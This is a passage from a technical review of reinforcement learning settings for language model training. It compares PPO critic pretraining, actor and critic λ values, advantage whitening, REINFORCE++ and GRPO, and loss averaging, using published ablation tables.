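The strongest evidence for pretraining is in *VAPO*, which removed one component at a time from a PPO setup for long reasoning. Scores are percentages on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts:

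| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 60 |
| Without critic pretraining | 11 |
| Without separate λ values | 33 |
| Without length-adaptive λ | 45 |
| Plain PPO | 5 |

Removing any one of four other components, including a wider upper clip limit and averaging the loss over tokens, lowered the score by 5 to 14 points. Critic pretraining was by far the most important. But these results come from one model on one kind of task, and they aren't an independent replication, because Yuan and all four co-authors also worked on *VAPO*.

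### Separate λ values for long reasoning

The actor and critic can use different values of λ. Yuan and colleagues keep λ = 1 for the critic's targets, so that the final score reaches every token undiminished, and use a smaller λ for the actor's advantages to reduce noise. They combine this with critic pretraining and call the method VC-PPO.

With the critic at λ = 1, they varied the actor's value:

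| Actor's λ | AIME | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% | 48.1% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% | 48.7% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% | 48.3% |
| 1 | 29.4% | 46.9% |

The last row is the notes' setting, and it did worst. This result is at odds with the notes, which recommend λ = 1 particularly for rule-based rewards, the kind Yuan and colleagues used. They attribute the result to noisy targets harming the critic's regression less than noisy advantages harm the actor's policy update.

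This evidence against λ = 1 is inconclusive. The differences outside AIME are small, and *VAPO* reports that another project, Open-Reasoner-Zero, used PPO with λ = 1 and performed about as well as methods without a critic. None of these papers makes this comparison for ordinary RLHF, with a reward model and responses of a few hundred tokens. λ = 1 seems a sensible default when the critic is untested, and 0.95 to 0.99 is worth trying for the actor once the critic predicts well.

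Yuan and colleagues also argue mathematically that a smaller λ for the actor adds no bias, whatever critic is used. However, their derivation removes only the baseline $V(s_t)$. The critic's predictions at later tokens remain in the formula, so a wrong critic still causes bias when λ is below 1. Their finding about inflated early advantages illustrates this.

*VAPO* goes further and sets the actor's λ from the response length $l$:

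$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05$$

This gives 0.8 for 100 tokens, 0.95 for 400, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000. The final score's direct influence falls to about 37% at a distance of $0.05l$ from the end, so at any length it mostly affects roughly the last twentieth of the response. Tokens near the beginning still get almost no direct signal from it and depend on the critic, which may be why pretraining the critic mattered so much.

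NVIDIA's library supports both separate and length-adaptive λ values, though they are off by default. OpenRLHF's guide lists a single λ.

### Clipping the critic's loss

PPO implementations often limit how far the critic's predictions can move on one batch. NVIDIA's guide gives the usual formula:

$$L_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\max\left((V - R)^2,\; (V_{\text{clip}} - R)^2\right)$$

$V_{\text{clip}}$ is the new prediction, restricted to within $\epsilon_v$ of the prediction made before the update. Suppose the old prediction is 0.4, the return is 1.0 and $\epsilon_v$ is 0.2. If the new prediction is 0.7, the clipped one is 0.6. The clipped error is larger, so it determines the loss, and because it is constant, its gradient is zero and it doesn't move the prediction any further. If the new prediction instead falls to 0.1, the unclipped error is larger, and its gradient raises the prediction toward the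 return.

The critic's clipping limit $\epsilon_v$ is in units of reward, unlike the limit on the actor's probability ratio. OpenRLHF's default is 0.5, so a critic that starts at 0 needs roughly ten batches to reach returns of around 5. This is another reason to normalize scores or pretrain the critic.

There is little evidence that clipping helps, though OpenAI's 2019 code and PPO-max both used it. Zheng and colleagues found that it conflicted with changes to the advantages, as mentioned earlier. They also found that training with clipping converged when they scaled the rewards as well, but they didn't isolate the benefit of clipping. NVIDIA leaves it off by default but sets it to 0.2 in its reference recipe.

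### Learning rates

The notes set the actor's learning rate to about a tenth of the SFT rate and the critic's to about twice the SFT rate. The published setups agree on a faster critic, but not on how much faster:

| Setup | SFT | Actor | Critic | Critic ÷ actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The notes | 5e-6 | 5e-7 | 9e-6 | 18 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 9.5e-6 | 5e-7 | 1.65e-6 | 3.3 |
| Yuan and colleagues | not given | 1e-6 | 2e-6 | 2 |

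The critic's learning rate is higher because the actor should stay close to the SFT model, while the critic has a new task to learn and must keep up as the actor changes. OpenRLHF's package page still used the notes' three values in its examples in fall 2026, and its reward model example also used 9e-6. None of these papers compares different ratios, so although a ratio of 18 has worked, it isn't known to be the best.

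OpenRLHF's default schedule raises the learning rate over the first 3% of training and then lowers it along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. Zheng and colleagues used a 10% warmup. OpenAI's 2019 code lowered the rate to zero.

#### Adam's epsilon

The same learning rate can produce different updates in different software. Adam divides a running average of the gradient, $\hat m$, by the square root of a running average of its square, $\hat v$. A small constant ε prevents division by a number near zero. PyTorch and TensorFlow put it in different places, which Huang and colleagues' equations show to be equivalent to:

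$$\text{PyTorch: } \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \varepsilon} \qquad\qquad \text{TensorFlow: } \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \varepsilon/\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}$$

Here $t$ is the step number and $\beta_2$ controls how slowly the average of squares changes. With the common value of 0.999, TensorFlow's ε is effectively 32 times larger than PyTorch's at the first step. If ε is 1e-5 and a weight's gradient is also 1e-5, PyTorch's first step moves that weight by 50% of the learning rate and TensorFlow's by about 3%. For a gradient of 1e-3, they move it by 99% and 76%. So TensorFlow's version mostly shrinks the updates to weights with tiny gradients, and the difference is small after about a thousand steps.

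The difference between PyTorch's and TensorFlow's Adam had a large effect on PPO. In the two-epoch test described earlier, the largest probability ratio was 1.81 with PyTorch's Adam and 1.23 with TensorFlow's. The approximate KL divergence between the updated and original actor was 0.0024 with PyTorch's and 0.0004 with TensorFlow's. When Huang and colleagues rewrote Adam in PyTorch using TensorFlow's formula, the KL divergence fell to 0.0004 and the largest ratio to 1.25, which is good evidence that the formula caused the difference.

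Results were similar with GPT-2, but with the larger gpt2-xl, PyTorch's Adam caused much bigger early spikes in KL and reward. In one run, KL from the reference model reached 17.5. Larger early steps also increase the next batch's KL penalty, so the disturbance can persist.

Switching to TensorFlow's Adam formula would do little in OpenRLHF, whose defaults are ε = 1e-8 and $\beta_2$ = 0.95. The effective ε would be only 4.5 times larger at the first step, which is still tiny. A user who wants to damp the early updates would have to raise ε itself. Otherwise, the low actor learning rate and the warmup have to keep those updates small.

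### The 2024 OpenRLHF run

Hu and colleagues tested these settings together on Llama 2 7B. They used 50,000 OpenOrca examples for SFT and about 200,000 comparisons from Anthropic, LMSYS and Open Assistant for the reward model. PPO then used 80,000 prompts drawn from those datasets, with the notes' learning rates for the actor and critic. The actor made one pass over each batch of 1,024 responses, in minibatches of 128, so a single pass through the prompts would take about 78 batches and 625 updates.

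They trained a DPO model on the same comparisons as the reward model, with a learning rate of 5e-7, a batch size of 128 and DPO's own β at 0.1. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with the SFT model's on 160 prompts:

| Comparison | Win rate | Standard error | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO against SFT | 63.52% | 3.83 | 2,165 |
| DPO against SFT | 60.06% | 3.83 | 1,934 |

PPO's reward rose steadily during training while KL stayed stable. PPO and DPO both clearly beat SFT, by 3.5 and 2.6 standard errors respectively. But the gap between them is only 3.46 points, less than one standard error, so the test doesn't establish that PPO is better. PPO's answers were also 12% longer, which may have raised its score with a GPT-4 judge, and the two models' answers were never compared directly with each other.

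The run is decent evidence that the whole set of tricks can produce stable training. Because it used all of them together, it can't show whether the critic's starting weights, the actor freeze or the 18-to-1 learning-rate ratio contributed.

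## Normalizing advantages, with and without a critic

Before updating the actor, most PPO implementations rescale the advantages. The usual method is the same whitening that OpenAI's code applies to rewards, but without adding the mean back:

$$\tilde A_t = \frac{A_t - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a set of advantages, and ε is a tiny constant. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, very large advantages can make an update too aggressive, and tiny ones can make it vanish.

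Subtracting the mean also corrects some of the critic's errors. Suppose an untrained critic predicts 2.0 everywhere, and two responses earn 1.0 and 0. Their advantages are −1 and −2, so the update would push down both responses, including the better one. After whitening, the advantages are +1 and −1. Whitening removes any error that is the same everywhere.

### Which advantages share a mean

OpenAI's 2019 code whitens advantages within each minibatch. In the 2024 OpenRLHF paper, Hu and colleagues recommend statistics computed across all GPUs. Suppose one GPU holds advantages of 1, 2 and 3, and another holds 7, 8 and 9:

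| Advantage | Whitened on its own GPU | Whitened across both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.22 | −1.29 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.96 |
| 3 | 1.22 | −0.64 |
| 7 | −1.22 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 9 | 1.22 | 1.29 |

Local whitening makes the two sets identical, so the update encourages the token with an advantage of 3 and discourages the one with 7. Global whitening keeps all six advantages in order. It adds almost no overhead, because each GPU only has to share a count, a sum and a sum of squares.

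The example is extreme. If each GPU holds hundreds of randomly assigned responses, the local means will be close to each other and the choice hardly matters. It matters more when each GPU holds only a few responses, especially with λ = 1. All the tokens in a response then have similar advantages, so the thousands of tokens in four long responses provide little more information than four numbers would.

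Hu and colleagues didn't test global whitening separately. Zheng and colleagues tested whitening within minibatches and clipping the advantages. They found that a tight clip on advantages had a similar effect to clipping rewards, but the right range was harder to find, so they preferred to work on the rewards. Their description of PPO-max doesn't include advantage normalization. OpenRLHF clips the critic's loss by default, so if a user also whitens advantages and a run becomes unstable, the conflict between the two could be a cause.

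### From the notes to REINFORCE++

If whitening can correct a critic that is wrong by a constant, it can also replace a critic that predicts nothing. REINFORCE++ is built on this idea. At the notes' setting of λ = 1, removing the critic's prediction from the advantage leaves only the sum of the remaining rewards:

$$A_t = r(x,y) - \beta \sum_{i=t}^{T} \log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

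Hu and colleagues then whiten these values over the whole batch:

$$\tilde A_t = \frac{A_t - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(A) + \varepsilon}$$

Without a critic, the batch mean serves as the baseline. In the earlier three-token example, the rewards were 0.050, 0.006 and 0.305, so the sums from each token to the end are 0.361, 0.311 and 0.305. If the batch has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the final advantages are 0.32, 0.22 and 0.21. PPO's clipped update is unchanged.

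This basic version needs only one response per prompt, but it uses the same baseline for every prompt. Suppose answers usually score about 0.9 on an easy prompt and 0.1 on a hard one, and the batch mean is 0.5. A below-average answer to the easy prompt, scoring 0.8, gets a positive advantage, and an above-average answer to the hard prompt, scoring 0.2, gets a negative one. These errors cancel on average over many samples, but they make each update noisier.

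The second variant, REINFORCE++ with baseline, addresses this by sampling several responses to each prompt and subtracting their mean reward first:

$$A' = R - \text{mean}_{\text{group}}(R), \qquad \tilde A = \frac{A' - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A')}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(A') + \varepsilon}$$

Every token in a response gets the same advantage, and the KL penalty moves to a separate k2 loss. Since each group's advantages already average zero, the second step mostly divides them by the batch's standard deviation.

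Hu and colleagues recommend the basic version for general RLHF, where prompt variety matters most, and the variant with a baseline for reasoning and tool use. In an appendix, they describe the advantage as zero for every token except the last. This contradicts the formulas above and would leave most tokens without a training signal, so implementations should follow the formulas.

### The case against per-prompt standard deviations

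GRPO also compares responses to the same prompt, but it divides by that group's own standard deviation:

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}_{\text{group}}(r)}{\text{std}_{\text{group}}(r) + \varepsilon}$$

Hu and colleagues object that when a group's rewards are nearly equal, the standard deviation approaches zero and the advantage "explodes". Suppose four responses have rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51. The mean is 0.5025 and the standard deviation is 0.0043, so the last response gets an advantage of 1.73. Rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1 would give it the same advantage, so if the 0.01 difference is reward model noise, GRPO gives that noise as much weight as a real success.

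But 1.73 is also the maximum for a group of four. The largest possible value in a group of $N$ is $\sqrt{N-1}$, because an outlier also increases the standard deviation. That is 2.65 for eight responses and 3.87 for sixteen. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero. So GRPO can amplify noise, but its advantages are bounded. Whitening over a batch allows larger values. If one response out of 1,024 is correct, its advantage is about 32.

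Noise amplification is mainly a problem with reward models, whose scores can differ by tiny amounts. With 0/1 rewards, the standard deviation in a group of four is either zero or at least 0.43.

Their second objection is a theorem that GRPO's advantage is biased. They write each reward as $r_i = \theta + \epsilon_i$, where θ is the prompt's true average and $\epsilon_i$ is the response's true advantage, and prove that

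$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde A_i \mid \epsilon_i] \neq \epsilon_i$$

This compares a rescaled quantity with an unscaled one. Dividing every advantage by 2 would also fail the test, even though it would only make the updates smaller. Global whitening fails it too, because with a very large batch it gives $\epsilon_i/\sigma$ instead of $\epsilon_i$.

What remains of the objection is that GRPO's scale varies from prompt to prompt. Take three prompts with eight responses each, of which 1, 4 and 7 are correct. The advantage of a correct response is:

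| Correct responses | Mean subtracted only | Divided by the group's deviation | Divided by the batch's deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.88 | 2.65 | 2.21 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.32 |

Dividing by the batch's standard deviation preserves the ratios in the second column, while dividing by the group's gives extra weight to very hard and very easy prompts. For a prompt with success rate $p$, the extra factor is about $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. With large groups, this amounts to maximizing $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$. This objective still rises with the success rate, and the theorem doesn't show that maximizing it produces worse models.

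Hu and colleagues also argue that GRPO overfits because it rewards a response for scoring higher than other responses to the same prompt. Their own variant with a baseline also rewards responses this way.

### The REINFORCE++ experiments

For general RLHF, Hu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 20,000 prompts, with a reward model trained on about 700,000 comparisons. They tested it on Chat-Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts:

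| Method | Responses per prompt | Score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 1 | 46.7 | 832 |
| GRPO | 4 | 46.8 | 860 |
| RLOO | 4 | 44.6 | 866 |
| ReMax | 1 + 1 | 45.1 | 805 |

RLOO uses the mean reward of the other responses as its baseline, and ReMax uses the reward of one response generated by picking the most likely token at each step. REINFORCE++ matched GRPO while using only one response per prompt, and its KL rose more slowly. This is good evidence that general RLHF doesn't need groups of responses, but it can't show that global whitening caused the result, because the methods also differ in their baselines and number of samples. The comparison also doesn't include a PPO run.

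The most dramatic result comes from training on just the 30 questions of AIME 2024 and testing on AIME 2025:

| Method | AIME 2024 (training) | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, any of 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| REINFORCE++ | 71.0% | 2.5% | 40.0% |

GRPO memorized the training questions and learned nothing transferable. However, the two models had not fitted the training set equally well. An earlier GRPO checkpoint, with a training score of 71%, might have done better on the test, so early stopping could explain some of the gap. Also, few practitioners would train on only 30 questions.

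With more data, the differences were smaller. On logic puzzles about knights and knaves, REINFORCE++ averaged 62.1 and GRPO 55.7, and the lead came from puzzles with four or more people. After training on the MATH dataset, REINFORCE++ scored higher on AIME 2024 (21.0 against 19.0) and AMC 2023 (60.5 against 59.2), while GRPO scored higher on MATH-500 (73 against 72).

The only comparison with PPO used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 base model that learned to solve competition problems with Python. Scores are averages over 32 attempts:

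| Method | AIME 2025 | Mean of the other four tests | Mean of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ with baseline | 27.18 | 23.33 | 24.10 |
| GRPO | 21.87 | 22.75 | 22.58 |
| PPO | 21.66 | 21.90 | 21.85 |

About 70% of the lead over GRPO comes from AIME 2025, where 5.3 points is fewer than two of the 30 questions. Without that test, the lead is 0.6 points. Hu and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs, or whether they warmed up PPO's critic, which made a large difference in *VAPO*. The result shows that a method without a critic can compete with PPO here, but is weak evidence that it is better.

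### Other tests of normalization

Hu and colleagues list three projects as independent validation of global normalization. But Hu co-wrote one of them, *Tricks or Traps?* (ICLR 2026), the study of reasoning tricks mentioned earlier.

In that study, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on math, using PPO's loss without a critic. Each batch had 128 prompts, with eight responses per prompt. For the base models, normalizing with the group's mean and the batch's standard deviation worked best. REINFORCE++ with baseline uses the same formula.

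Their results were less favorable to the basic version's formula. On easy problems, the model soon got nearly everything right, so the batch's standard deviation shrank toward zero and dividing by it destabilized training. Leaving out the division fixed this, but made little difference on hard problems, where rewards stayed varied. So the danger that Hu and colleagues attribute to GRPO's small groups also exists when normalizing over a whole batch.

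In a much larger study independent of Hu, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training choices, mostly on math with an 8-billion-parameter model. In every run they subtracted the group's mean, then either divided by the group's standard deviation, divided by the batch's, or did not divide at all. The three methods performed similarly. They chose the batch's standard deviation for their final recipe, ScaleRL, because they considered it theoretically sound and "marginally better".

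For comparison, computing the model's final layer in higher precision raised the estimated performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and repeated ScaleRL runs varied by about 0.02. Khatri and colleagues also ran 16,000-GPU-hour tests that reverted one part of the recipe at a time, and most versions reached a similar ceiling. *Magistral* (2025), a paper on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, likewise reports no significant difference between whitening by minibatch, whitening by group and not normalizing.

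The choice may matter so little because Adam largely cancels any factor that multiplies the whole gradient. Dividing every advantage in a batch by the same number therefore changes little unless that number shifts abruptly or the loss has other terms. GRPO's division does change the balance between prompts, but apparently not enough to matter much with 0/1 rewards. These tests are weaker evidence about chat training, where reward model scores are continuous and their spread can differ far more between groups. They also don't cover the basic version of REINFORCE++, which has no group mean.

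### Averaging the loss over tokens

The notes recommend averaging the loss over tokens instead of over responses, and they report better final performance without giving a test. Suppose a batch has one response of 100 tokens and another of 900:

| Averaging | Weight of each short-response token | Weight of each long-response token | Long response's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| By response | 0.5% | 0.056% | 50% |
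| By token | 0.1% | 0.1% | 90% |

Averaging by response gives each token in a long response less weight, so a long wrong answer is penalized less per token than a short one. This can encourage rambling. Averaging by token removes this effect but lets long responses dominate the update.

Liu and colleagues found that token averaging helped the 8-billion-parameter base model, especially on hard problems. For the post-trained version, averaging by response worked better on most datasets. Since RLHF normally starts from an SFT model, the notes' advice may not apply to their intended readers, though SFT alone is much less extensive than Qwen3's post-training.

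Khatri and colleagues got the best results from averaging by prompt, which pools the tokens of all responses to one prompt and then gives each prompt equal weight. This may not contradict Liu and colleagues, because the two papers classify DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, differently. Khatri and colleagues classify it as averaging by prompt, while Liu and colleagues use it as their example of token averaging. Because the names are used inconsistently, comparing libraries requires checking their formulas.

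### When a critic still helps

Group averages give every token in a response the same credit, a limitation that no choice of standard deviation can fix. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) found that the average reward of eight responses was a poor approximation of the value at each point in a response. In the same experiments, methods with a critic learned more from each sample than methods without one.

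The most thorough comparison is by Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*. They did more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and gave PPO and GRPO the same actor loss. They found that the better method depends on the batch size (the number of responses used for each actor update).

Their explanation treats each update as an arrow that should point in the direction of the true gradient. An estimator has an alignment $c$, which is how well its average arrow points that way, and a noise scale $\nu$. With batch size $B$, the expected match is approximately

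$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

A critic reduces noise, but its errors can lower the alignment when λ is below 1. As an invented example, suppose PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, and GRPO has $c = 0.9$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. At a batch size of 100, PPO's match is 0.57 and GRPO's is 0.27. At 10,000, PPO's is 0.80 and GRPO's is 0.86, because larger batches average out noise but can't correct a wrong direction. The formula predicted the match well in simulated control tasks, where Wei and colleagues could measure the true gradient closely.

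The language model results followed the same pattern:

- **Math, with a 3-billion-parameter model:** the best PPO version led by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batch sizes of 4 and 16. At 1,024 and 4,096, GRPO tied or beat every PPO version.
- **Command-line tasks, with a 4-billion-parameter model:** PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512. At 2,048 the methods were within 0.6 points of each other.

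The critic's extra compute was worthwhile only in runs with small batches. On the command-line tasks, PPO with a batch size of 128 matched GRPO with 512, using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29% less compute.

Wei and colleagues pretrained the critics in these PPO runs and showed them information hidden from the actor, such as the correct answer to a math problem. An ordinary RLHF run lacks these aids. The command-line comparison used only one training run per setting, and neither task used a reward model trained on human preferences.

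Still, the results help explain why Hu could drop the critic. The REINFORCE++ paper describes batches of 1,024 or more responses as typical, and at that size a critic added little in Wei and colleagues' math runs. But Wei and colleagues count batch size in responses per update, not per round of generation. The 2024 OpenRLHF run generated 1,024 responses at a time and updated on 128, and at that size PPO still had a clear lead on the command-line tasks.
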